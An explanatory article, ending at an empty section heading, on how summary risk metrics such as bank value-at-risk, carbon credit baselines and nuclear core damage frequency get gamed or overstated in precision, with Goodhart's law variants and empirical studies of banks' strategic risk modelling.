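# Gaming and False Precision in Risk Metrics: Banking, Carbon Offsets, Nuclear Power and AI

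## Three numbers that regulators rely on

A summary risk metric is one number, or a short set of numbers, that represents the risk of an activity and has consequences attached to it. A bank reports how much it might lose on its trading, and that figure determines how much capital it must hold. The owner of a nuclear plant calculates how often an accident might wreck the reactor core, and cites the result when asking permission to change the plant. The carbon market uses a similar number, the tonnes of greenhouse gas that a project's developer claims to have kept out of the air. Gaming means improving the number in ways that leave the risk unchanged or increase it. False precision means stating the number more exactly than the evidence supports. Both problems have occurred in banking, carbon offsets and nuclear power, and people now propose summary numbers for AI as well.

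Regulators want a number mostly because they cannot inspect everything. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) explains that large banks are so complex that outsiders cannot observe their true risks at a reasonable cost, so they depend on information from the banks themselves. A number lets a supervisor set a limit, compare one bank with another, and act when a bank crosses the limit without first arguing over every position in the trading book. But the supervisor has to trust whoever calculated the number, or find a way to check their work.

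### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. In symbols, let $L$ be the loss over the period and $\alpha$ the confidence level. VaR is then the smallest amount $\ell$ for which the chance of losing no more than $\ell$ is at least $\alpha$:

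$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{\ell : P(L \le \ell) \ge \alpha\}$$

VaR is expressed in money. The Basel Committee, the body of banking supervisors that writes international capital standards, describes VaR in *Calculation of RWA for market risk* as a measure of the "worst expected loss". That phrase is easy to misread, because VaR marks where the bad days begin and doesn't measure how bad they get. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of $10 million even if one typically loses $11 million on its bad days and the other $500 million.

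VaR became part of international bank regulation in January 1996, when the Committee extended its capital rules to losses from movements in market prices. Banks had asked to use their own in-house models in place of a standard method that the Committee had put forward in 1993, and the Committee agreed, on conditions. According to the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), a bank using its own model had to compute VaR every day at the 99% level, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, from at least one year of market data. The bank then had to hold capital, meaning shareholders' funds and similar money that can absorb losses, equal to the higher of two amounts: the previous day's VaR, or a multiplier times the average VaR of the preceding 60 business days. With $m$ for the multiplier, which starts at 3, the requirement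 on day $t$ is:

$$K_t = \max\left(\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\; m \times \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\mathrm{VaR}_{t-i}\right)$$

Suppose a bank's one-day VaR is steady at $10 million. The Committee let banks scale a shorter-period figure up to ten days. Banks usually do this by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, which is correct if daily results are independent and equally variable. The ten-day VaR is then about $32 million, and tripling it gives a capital requirement of about $95 million. If the bank switches to a model that produces a 20% lower VaR for the same positions, the requirement falls by about $19 million.

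Some commenters on the draft argued that banks' models were precise enough without a multiplier. The Committee kept it, partly because capital based on a daily loss estimate has to cover losses that build up over a long bad period, and partly because it doubted that the models were so precise. Extreme price moves happen more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and most models looked only at end-of-day positions. The choice of 3 was a judgement about how much margin to allow for prolonged losses and the models' weaknesses.

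The Committee also tied the multiplier to backtesting, the comparison of earlier risk estimates with the losses that followed. A day when the trading loss exceeds the reported VaR counts as an exception. According to Begley and colleagues, a bank with four or fewer exceptions in the past year is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of 3. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises, and a bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where it is 4. In the example above, a multiplier of 4 would raise the requirement from $95 million to about $126 million.

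Regulators are partway through replacing VaR. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Basel Committee acknowledged in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* that the 1996 rules did not capture some key risks, and it added a capital charge for defaults and credit downgrades. It later based the capital calculation on expected shortfall, which is the average of the losses beyond VaR and so, unlike VaR, reflects how large those losses are. The Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the confidence level at 97.5% and requires banks to calibrate the figure to a period of market stress. Banks still design the model themselves, within minimum standards, and the new rules still use VaR for backtesting.

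Countries have adopted the change at different times. Canada and Japan had done so by mid-2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). It becomes binding in the EU on 1 January 2027, and the UK plans to bring in the part on internal models in 2028. In the United States, VaR still helps set the largest banks' capital, three decades after the amendment. A March 2026 proposal would replace the market-risk measure that uses it, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote by the end of the year.

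### Carbon credits

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has avoided emitting or has removed from the air. Developers earn credits for protecting forests, building wind farms, handing out efficient cookstoves and destroying industrial waste gases, among other things. For a project that cuts emissions, the general formula is:

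$$\text{Credits} = E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{project}} - E_{\text{leakage}}$$

All the terms are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over a stated period, often a year. Baseline emissions are an estimate of what would have been emitted without the project, and project emissions are what was emitted with it. Leakage is the increase in emissions the project causes elsewhere, as when loggers kept out of one forest move to another.

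Credits equal the baseline minus project emissions and leakage, so a change in the baseline produces a larger percentage change in the credits. A forest project with a baseline of 100,000 tonnes, project emissions of 40,000 tonnes and leakage of 10,000 tonnes earns 50,000 credits. If the baseline is 20% higher and the forest is exactly the same, the project earns 70,000 credits, or 40% more.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer calculates the reductions using a published method, an accepted third party audits the result, and the credits then go into a registry. The method may come from an international body such as the Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, from a government such as California's, or from a private organisation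 such as Verra. The word "regulator" applies only loosely in this market, because private standard-setters do much of what a regulator would normally do.

Buyers use credits to meet voluntary climate targets and legal obligations, such as those under emissions trading schemes, carbon taxes or the international scheme for airlines. Probst and colleagues counted credits for 3.3 billion tonnes issued by two mechanisms under the Kyoto Protocol, and for another 1.9 billion issued by independent mechanisms. When a buyer uses a credit for a tonne that the project did not really save, a tonne of the buyer's own emissions is not offset.

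The baseline must also account for additionality, the requirement that the activity would not have happened without the revenue from selling credits. If a wind farm would have been built anyway, the correct baseline already includes it, and the project should earn no credits however much clean electricity it produces.

A carbon credit measures avoided harm, so it is not strictly a risk metric. It is worth including because, as with the risk metrics, an interested party calculates the number, a payment or permission follows, and outsiders have no direct way to look up the right answer. It is also the clearest example of a number that depends on a hypothetical alternative. Some proposed measures of AI risk do too, since they estimate what a model adds to what people could already do without it.

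### Core damage frequency

Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the core. A value of $10^{-5}$ per reactor-year means that one such accident is expected in every 100,000 years of operating one reactor.

Nobody could estimate a frequency that low by counting accidents, so engineers build it up from its parts in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They start from a list of initiating events, such as the loss of power from the grid or a broken pipe. For each event they trace which pieces of equipment and which human actions would have to fail before the core was damaged, and they estimate how likely those failures are. With $f_i$ for the yearly frequency of initiating event $i$, the sum over all the events on the list is:

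$$\mathrm{CDF} = \sum_i f_i \times P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event } i)$$

The very small numbers come from multiplying moderately small ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant loses grid power about three times in 100 years, both backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and the operators fail to restore cooling in time in one of ten such cases. This chain contributes $0.03 \times 0.001 \times 0.1$, or $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per reactor-year. No one has observed an event that rare at the plant, and the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption about how often both generators fail together.

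The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), written as part of a study of the Fukushima accident, places this calculation within a wider definition of risk as a set of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences. CDF comes from a Level 1 assessment, which stops at damage to the core. Level 2 goes on to the release of radioactive material from the containment, and Level 3 to injuries, deaths and economic losses. The definition also requires the set of scenarios to be complete, or at least to include all the important ones, and any scenario left out counts as zero in the sum above.

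American plant owners produce these assessments themselves. As of 2014, every plant had one and most owners updated it about every three years, although no rule required one for existing reactors. Those reactors' licences were based on engineering requirements such as backup systems and safety margins. New plants did need Level 1 and Level 2 assessments. Owners and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used the results to judge proposed modifications, decide whether maintenance could go ahead with the reactor running, and direct inspections. Owners could also use the calculated change in risk to support a request to amend their licence.

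The regulator had its own independent risk model of every plant, which its staff compared with the owner's. Carbon markets have no close equivalent. Detailed reviews of the owners' work were rarer. The National Research Council reported that, for existing plants, the regulator carried out such a review only when an owner submitted its assessment to support a change to the plant's licensing basis. An owner that never requested such a change might therefore never have its assessment reviewed in detail.

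### What an outsider can check

In each of these fields, the party that does the calculation, or pays a contractor to do it, gains from a favourable answer. A lower VaR frees capital that a bank would otherwise have to raise or hold back from other uses. An offset project that earns more credits has more to sell. A nuclear plant's owner gains less directly, but a favourable risk estimate can help win approval for work that keeps the reactor running and earning. These incentives make errors in one direction more profitable than errors in the other, but they don't show that anyone cheats, and the evidence that some have cheated varies a good deal between the fields.

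The true quantity is also hidden in each case, though how much an outsider can learn by waiting varies widely. VaR is a forecast about fairly frequent losses. At the 99% level, a correct model should produce two or three exceptions (days when losses exceed VaR) in a year of 250 trading days, so evidence builds up quickly, if noisily. If the days are independent, a correct model will still leave the green zone about one year in nine by bad luck, and a poor model that produces exceptions on 3% of days will stay in it about one year in eight. One year of backtesting therefore gives some evidence about a bank's model, and several years give much more, provided that the model and the markets don't change in the meantime.

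Core damage is far too rare for regulators to check its calculated frequency against operating experience in the same way. If 100 reactors run for 50 years, they accumulate 5,000 reactor-years. If the true frequency is $10^{-5}$ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no core damage in that time is about 95%. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the chance is still about 61%. Fifty years without core damage would barely distinguish the two frequencies, and for most of that time the calculation itself is the main evidence of the risk.

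Waiting does not help in the same way with a carbon credit, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. Satellites can show how much forest is standing ten years later, but not how much would have been standing if nobody had sold credits. Researchers can estimate that afterwards by comparing the project with similar land or households outside it, but the estimate depends on how similar the comparison group was.

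## What counts as gaming a risk metric

Gaming a risk metric means using a permitted calculation to improve the reported number without reducing the risk. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10 on some measure of risk, and a firm that would have reported 12 reports 10. The firm gamed the metric if it found a permitted method that gives 10 for the same operations. But it may instead have made its operations safer, or it may have reported a wrong number by mistake or by lying. Finding that a number was wrong is therefore not enough to show gaming.

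The regulator sees a 10 in every case and cannot tell the cases apart. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the same difficulty in the English health service. In the early 2000s the government published ratings of hospitals and ambulance services, and managers who missed their targets risked dismissal. When an organisation reported that it had met a target, the ministry could not tell whether all was well or whether the organisation had neglected unmeasured work, met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or manipulated the data. The targets were mostly for waiting times rather than risks, but the organisations supplied much of the data themselves, as banks and reactor owners do.

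### Gaming and its lookalikes

A firm that lowers a risk metric from 12 to 10 by selling a dangerous position or replacing a faulty pump has reduced its actual risk, so this isn't gaming, even if the firm acted only to satisfy the regulator.

Investigators should expect to find many honest errors. When auditors made spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three, according to Bevan and Hood. Some of the other 16 may also have misreported deliberately without leaving evidence. Still, counting all 19 as gaming could have overstated the number of trusts that gamed about sixfold.

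Fraud involves a false statement of fact. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. If staff knew that an ambulance had taken longer, they falsified a record. Hospitals had to move emergency patients into a bed within 12 hours, and some complied by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. This exploits the definition of a bed, and an auditor might find nothing false in the records. The definition of gaming literally covers both acts, but separating fraud is useful because the remedies differ. An audit can catch a false time, but preventing hospitals from counting trolleys requires a better definition of a bed.

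Selection can make a risk score misleading even when no one manipulates it. Suppose a regulator offers lighter inspection to plants that score below 10, and the scoring formula happens to leave out flooding. Coastal plants score well and sign up. Their true risk is higher than their scores indicate, though no plant has changed its operations or its calculation.

Picking easy cases is different because the organisation does act on the number. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (1993) examines an American programme that judged training providers by their clients' employment and earnings after the course, rather than by how much these had improved. A provider could score better by teaching better, but it could also game the measure by replacing people who were hard to place with people who would have found work anyway.

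### Hard cases

Model shopping means choosing among permitted models by the results they give rather than by their accuracy. Suppose the rules permit methods A and B, and a firm switches from A to B, which is cheaper to run and gives a risk figure of 10 where A gives 12. The switch alone doesn't show whether the firm wanted the lower cost or the lower figure. If the firm would still have switched had B given 14, it was saving money, but if it would have stayed with A, it was model shopping. Nobody can test this on a single firm, but a regulator who sees many such choices can check whether firms adopt cheaper methods as readily when the risk figure goes up.

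Method B might also be more accurate. If the true risk was 10 all along, the switch corrected an overestimate. The switch fits the letter of the definition, because the number fell and the risk didn't, but it would be unreasonable to call a correction gaming. The definition should therefore cover only changes that make the number a worse guide to the risk.

A firm can game a risk metric by correcting errors selectively. Suppose a calculation contains ten errors that each add 0.1 to the reported risk and ten that each subtract 0.1, so that they cancel. The firm finds all 20 but fixes only the ten that overstate its risk. Each fix is correct, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all, but the reported risk is now 1 too low.

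Some improvements are real but temporary. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waiting times. Patients who came in that period presumably did wait less. Whether a temporary improvement counts as gaming depends on what the number is meant to measure. This was gaming because the government used the figure to judge the hospitals' normal service.

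Gaming can also leave some people better off. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied carmakers that met European carbon rules by gaming emission ratings. The gaming misled buyers, but it also saved the carmakers money, and in the study's simulations enough of the saving reached buyers through lower prices that they gained on balance. The emissions that the ratings missed still occurred. Courty and Marschke, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied staff in a large government organisation who reported outcomes strategically to maximise their awards. The study tested whether this reporting affected only the accounts or also took time from useful work, and found that it harmed the organisation's true goal. So it seems best to define gaming without reference to its overall harm, and to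 measure the harm separately.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to base policy on the quantity of money in the economy, and each tended to pick whichever measure of money had tracked incomes most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it as a means of control. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his conference paper as the first reference to the law. The paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with the troubles of the system that Britain had adopted in 1971.

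*Goodhart's law* (2018), a central-banking blog's repost of what appears to be Goodhart's own account, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Oil shocks and inflation had disturbed these relationships anyway, but the worst breakdowns were in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. According to the account, authorities who set a target also want to show that it works, and may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. Supervisors may therefore not be neutral judges of a risk metric either.

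Goodhart's law holds that using a number for control can spoil it, but gives no mechanism. Marilyn Strathern's 1997 rewording, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) paraphrases, is now more familiar: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too strong as a universal claim. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal, which the paper calls the tails of the discrepancy. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and shows that long tails make harm more likely.

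The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more heavily decision-makers use a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. He gave the example of police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Some failed to record complaints, which corrupted the figure. Some also distorted justice itself by giving burglars lighter punishment for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including ones they hadn't committed. He also thought people in Chicago rightly trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote had far more safeguards, because jobs and power depended on the votes and until recently little had depended on the census.

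Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a reward can do damage even if the measure is accurate and nobody falsifies anything. Their agent has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A teacher, for example, might teach basic skills, which tests measure, and also curiosity or creative thinking, which they don't. Let $B_1$ be the benefit to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and $B_2$ the same for the unmeasured task. Let $s$ be the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the measured task has no measurement error, the best reward per unit of measured performance is:

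$$\alpha = B_1 - s\,B_2$$

With $B_1 = B_2 = 10$ and $s = 0.6$, the employer should pay 4 per unit rather than 10. If every hour on one task comes out of the other, so that $s = 1$, the best reward is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when part of the work can be measured well. They also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. Similarly, a penalty tied to the hazards a risk metric measures can draw attention away from those outside the calculation, even though the reported number is correct.

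The most detailed classification comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, who distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart:

- **Regressional:** choosing whatever scores best on a noisy measure also selects for favourable noise.
- **Extremal:** the measure reaches a range where the old relationship fails, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can handle and the gauge reads too low.
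- **Causal:** the regulator's own action changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals responds to the measure. In colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails, catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves gaming, but the regressional variant is easy to mistake for it. Suppose firms' true risks average 12, honest measurement errors vary as widely as the true risks do, and both follow a bell curve. A firm that reports 8 then has an expected true risk of 10. A regulator who rewards the firms with the lowest reports will find that they are, on average, riskier than they claimed, even though they all reported honestly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant as the easiest to correct, because a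 regulator who knows the size of the noise can adjust extreme reports towards the average. That adjustment does not correct for firms that respond by changing what they report.

### When gaming is the cheaper choice

Whether a firm games a number depends partly on what the alternatives cost. Take a firm with a true risk of 12 and a limit of 10. Removing one unit of real risk costs 5. Taking one unit off the report by gaming costs 1, plus a penalty of 15 per unit if the regulator detects it. With $r$ for the cost of real reduction, $g$ for the direct cost of gaming, $p$ for the chance of detection and $F$ for the penalty, a firm that considers only money will game if:

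$$g + pF < r$$

At a 20% chance of detection, gaming has an expected cost of $1 + 0.2 \times 15 = 4$ a unit. This is less than the 5 it costs to reduce risk, so the firm games and expects to pay 8 instead of 10 for the two units it needs. At 30%, gaming costs 5.5 a unit, so the firm reduces its risk. The two costs are equal at about 27%.

Tightening the limit doesn't help if detection stays at 20%. If the regulator lowers the limit to 8, the firm games four units instead of two and its true risk remains 12. The reported risk looks better to the regulator but is further from the truth. The form of the penalty also matters. If the fine is a flat 15 regardless of how much the firm games, two units of gaming at a 30% chance of detection cost $2 + 4.5 = 6.5$, against 10 for real reduction. A flat fine can therefore deter a small understatement but fail to deter a large one.

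Suppose the penalty comes later, and let $d$ be what the firm would pay today to avoid a payment of 1 at that date. The cost of gaming becomes $g + d\,pF$. At a 30% chance of detection, the firm goes back to gaming once $d$ falls below 0.89. If the penalty comes a year later, the firm games if its funding costs more than 12.5% a year. If it comes three years later, a rate of just over 4% is enough.

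A firm that has only 6 to spend and can't borrow cannot pay 10 for real reduction today, but it can pay 2 to game the report. It may also fail before the penalty arrives. With a 40% chance of failing first, the expected penalty at 30% detection drops from 4.5 to 2.7 a unit, which brings the total expected cost of gaming to 3.7 a unit. On this reasoning, the weakest firms have the strongest motive to understate their risk, and they are often the ones whose risk a regulator most needs to know.

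Gaming is more tempting when other people bear the harm than when the firm does. If each unit of real reduction also saves the firm 1.5 in its own accident or trading losses, the net cost of that unit falls from 5 to 3.5, and the firm chooses real reduction even when the chance of detecting gaming is 20%.

People also differ in how willing they are to game a metric when it would benefit them. Bevan and Hood describe some managers who volunteer their own failures, and others who don't volunteer them but won't manipulate data either. Bevan and Hood worry that both groups will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and begin to game. Competition may speed this up. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that a corrective policy roughly triples the private benefit to a single firm that games while all the others are honest.

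### Telling gaming from error

Investigators can rarely observe a firm's reasons, so they look for patterns that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce, such as a long run of errors in the firm's favour. Mistakes unrelated to the firm's interest should sometimes hurt it. But a whole industry can understate its risk because the standard method leaves something out, and firms that a regulator picked for their low reports will tend to have understated their risk by chance (regressional error). Firms may also look harder for mistakes that cost them money, which leaves more errors in their favour without any false entry. It is hard to say when neglecting those other errors becomes deliberate.

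Errors that grow with the incentive to game a metric are stronger evidence of gaming, because a fixed flaw in the method would not produce this pattern. Reynaert and Sallee found that the gaming of fuel-consumption ratings increased sharply after aggressive policy reforms. Studies of banks' trading risk also use this test. The test alone can't rule out a third factor that changes at the same time. For example, a bank is likely to be short of capital when markets are turbulent, and turbulence makes risk models fail even when no one is gaming them.

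A simple chart can show clustering at a threshold. The number of ambulance responses should fall gradually as response times get longer. Some English services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes. Waiting times in emergency departments had a much smaller peak at their four-hour target. Real effort could explain some of that peak, since staff may hurry to treat a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes. Checking for clusters also won't catch a firm that understates its risk by a wide margin and reports a figure far from the limit.

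If the true goal is observable, an investigator can check whether the measure tracked it better before anything depended on the measure. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke infer gaming from a fall in the correlation between the measure and the goal once the measure takes effect. In the later *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, they report evidence consistent with distortion in a public-sector organisation. The correlation can also fall without gaming. If every poor performer improves, the scores bunch together, which can lower the correlation. The mix of participants may also change. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, which applies the test to a profit measure used in setting pay, therefore corrects for firms choosing whether to adopt the measure.

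The remaining test is to have someone else do the calculation. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of patients spending less than four hours in English emergency departments, compared with 77% in a survey of patients. A gap that large needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove intent, because patients may misremember how long they waited or count from a different moment than the hospital does. Agreement between two calculations doesn't prove accuracy either. For a quantity like core damage frequency, which nobody can check against experience, a second analyst who works from the same list of possible accidents will leave out the same ones.

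## Choosing the bank model that reports less risk

A bank can lower its reported value-at-risk (VaR) by changing how it calculates the figure, without selling anything. The 1996 Basel rules fix the confidence level, the ten-day loss period and a minimum of one year of price history, but they leave most other choices to the bank, subject to its supervisor's approval of the model. Two careful banks with identical portfolios can therefore report quite different risks, and a bank that wants to report less risk can look for a model that produces a lower figure.

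### How permitted choices move value-at-risk

The length of the price history can matter a great deal. Suppose a bank holds a $1 billion portfolio. In each of three calm years its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily results) was 1% of its value, and in one stressed year it was 3%. If daily results follow a bell curve, the loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on one day in 100. A bank that uses only the latest year of prices, a calm one, reports a one-day VaR of about $23 million. If it uses all four years, it averages the squares of the volatilities:

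$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 3^2}{4}} \approx 1.73$$

With a volatility of 1.73%, the one-day VaR is about $40 million. Scaling to ten days and applying the multiplier of 3 gives a capital requirement, for the same positions, of about $221 million on the short history and $382 million on the long one.

Either figure could be the better forecast. If the next year is calm, $23 million is right and the bank will almost never lose $40 million in a day. If the next year is stressed, both figures are too low, and the bank would lose more than $23 million on about 55 trading days and more than $40 million on about 22. A longer history can also lower VaR. If the stressed year is the most recent, the one-year figure is $70 million and the four-year figure is still $40 million.

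Banks also choose a simulation method. In historical simulation, the bank applies each past day's price changes to its current portfolio, ranks the resulting losses and takes the one that only 1% of days exceed. In Monte Carlo simulation, it fits a statistical model to past prices, draws thousands of random scenarios from it and revalues the portfolio in each. Monte Carlo can produce price moves worse than any in the historical data, but their size depends on the distribution the bank assumes. In the example, historical simulation on all four years would give about $53 million. Monte Carlo with a single bell curve fitted to the same data would give only $40 million, because one bell curve understates how often the stressed year produced very large losses. With a different distribution, Monte Carlo could give the higher figure.

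The third choice is between calculating a ten-day loss directly and multiplying a one-day loss by the square root of ten. The scaled figure is $74 million on the calm year's data, which is right if daily results are independent. The ten-day figure should be about $80 million if losses tend to continue slightly, with a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive days, and about $67 million if they tend to reverse, with a correlation of -0.1. A year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, too few to estimate a one-in-100 loss, so a bank that calculates the figure directly has to use overlapping periods, a longer history or more assumptions.

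### What banks chose

To find out how much these choices matter in practice, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, went through the public reports of 17 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019. They recorded which methods each bank disclosed and compared the banks' VaR and exceptions, allowing for size, profitability and market volatility. These are the main estimates from a draft of the study:

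| Modelling choice | Reported VaR | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, alone or with another method | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Scaling a one-day figure to ten days | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| More than one year of price history | About 50% higher | 38% more |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. Few banks changed their simulation method, so the 10% figure is only weakly significant, and less demanding comparisons put the effect at 19% to 30%. Only one bank changed the length of its price history during the period, so the 50% figure compares different banks, which may also differ in other ways. That figure also approximates a coefficient of 0.52 on the logarithm of VaR, which converts to an increase of about 68%. When a bank published only a one-day VaR, the researchers scaled it up to ten days themselves, so some of the 13% effect of the ten-day calculation may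 reflect their scaling rather than the bank's own capital calculation.

The extra exceptions at banks that used long data histories came mainly from the financial crisis. The worked example suggests that this happened because, once a crisis has begun, older calm years dilute the recent turbulence and keep the risk estimate down. A supervisor who only required banks to use more data would raise reported risk in some years and lower it in others.

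A bank with little equity (the shareholders' own money) gains most from a lower capital requirement. Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. The less conservative methods rarely led to penalties. Higher capital charges begin at five exceptions a year, or 1.25 a quarter, and the average bank had 0.35 a quarter, so most banks could have had some more without a higher charge.

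In the published version of the study, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) report that banks using the softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it to the regulator. At least for the simulation method, this counts against an innocent explanation for part of the pattern, which is that a bank with simple, low-risk positions might reasonably pick a simple method.

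Supervisors may have limited model shopping where they had to approve a change. In the draft, Mariathasan and colleagues identified 252 approved model changes, roughly 60% of which lowered capital requirements. Low-equity banks were 12% to 14% less likely than others to get approval for a stricter model, but no more likely to get approval for a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues infer that low-equity banks asked for looser models more often and that supervisors rejected some of those requests. The researchers had no record of rejected applications, however, so low-equity banks may not have asked more often. In countries with more supervisors per bank, high- and low-equity banks made more similar modelling choices.

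### Banks short of capital had more exceptions

An accurate VaR should produce exceptions equally often whether the portfolio is risky or safe, because VaR rises with the portfolio's risk. Begley and colleagues used this to look for under-reporting in 497 quarterly observations of 16 commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. They compared each bank with its own average, so that a lasting lack of modelling skill would not affect the result, and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

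When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. The average capital charge for trading risk among these banks in 2008 was about $1.7 billion, so an understatement of that size would have cut a typical bank's charge by more than $300 million.

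The effect was larger where banks had more to gain from under-reporting. It was concentrated in banks whose trading was large relative to their equity, and it was nearly twice as strong after a bank's share price fell by at least 5%, when raising new equity is harder. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Begley and colleagues also found weak statistical evidence that reported VaR rose less with past market volatility at banks with low equity, as it would if those banks used their discretion to keep volatility estimates down.

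#### The backtesting zones

To deter under-reporting, regulators treat banks differently in each of the three backtesting zones. They leave a green-zone bank's model alone. In the yellow zone, which starts at five exceptions a year, the bank must prove its model is sound and may have to hand over detailed trading data. In the red zone, regulators presume the model is inaccurate and can make the bank use a standard formula that requires more capital.

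The capital multiplier jumps from 3 to 3.4 at the fifth exception and reaches 3.75 at the eighth, which is a rather mild penalty. If a bank understates its VaR by 20% and its results follow a bell curve, it should expect about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three. Its multiplier then rises to 3.75, and since $0.8 \times 3.75 = 3$, it holds the same capital as a bank that reported accurately. The higher multiplier cancels the saving from then on, but it doesn't recover what the bank saved before the exceptions accumulated. A bank that badly needs capital this year may accept that, although it also risks closer scrutiny.

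Begley and colleagues looked for a change in banks' behaviour at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank still in the green zone has a strong reason to avoid further exceptions, because crossing into yellow brings scrutiny and the first rise in the multiplier. A bank that expects to be in the yellow zone anyway has less reason to avoid another. Banks with three or fewer exceptions over the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38.

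That is a large jump, but the higher group contains only 24 observations. Banks with many past exceptions may also have poor models, which will keep producing exceptions. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared only banks with between two and seven past exceptions, and the gap hardly changed (0.50 against 2.48). They found no meaningful effect when they placed the boundary at other points. It is hard to conclude much more from so few observations, and a bank with seven recent exceptions may well have a worse model than one with two.

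### Did the models simply get worse in the crisis?

Many models failed during the crisis, whether or not banks had gamed them. A correct 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks in the study by Begley and colleagues averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. In the worked example, a bank with only calm data would have had dozens of exceptions in a stressed year even if it had chosen its method in good faith.

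This could also produce the link with equity. If some banks held more of the assets that did worst in the crisis, they would have lost equity, and their models, built on data from calmer years, would have kept failing in the following quarters. Controlling for shocks common to all banks doesn't rule this out, because the crisis would have hit these banks harder than others.

Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. The link with equity remained when they left out 2007 to give banks time to update their models, when they adjusted for each bank's exposure to shares and mortgage-backed securities, and when they used a bank's recent exceptions as a sign of a poor model. But when they left out the third quarter of 2007 through the end of 2009, the effect within banks was no longer distinguishable from zero.

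The evidence for under-reporting by banks with low equity comes mostly from the period when failing models are the most plausible alternative explanation. Incentives probably explain part of the pattern, since it was stronger where banks had more to gain, but these data aren't enough to determine how large that part was. The study of modelling choices helps somewhat because it uses direct data on those choices instead of inferences from exceptions, though it doesn't show why the banks made them.

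#### Banks that reported too much risk

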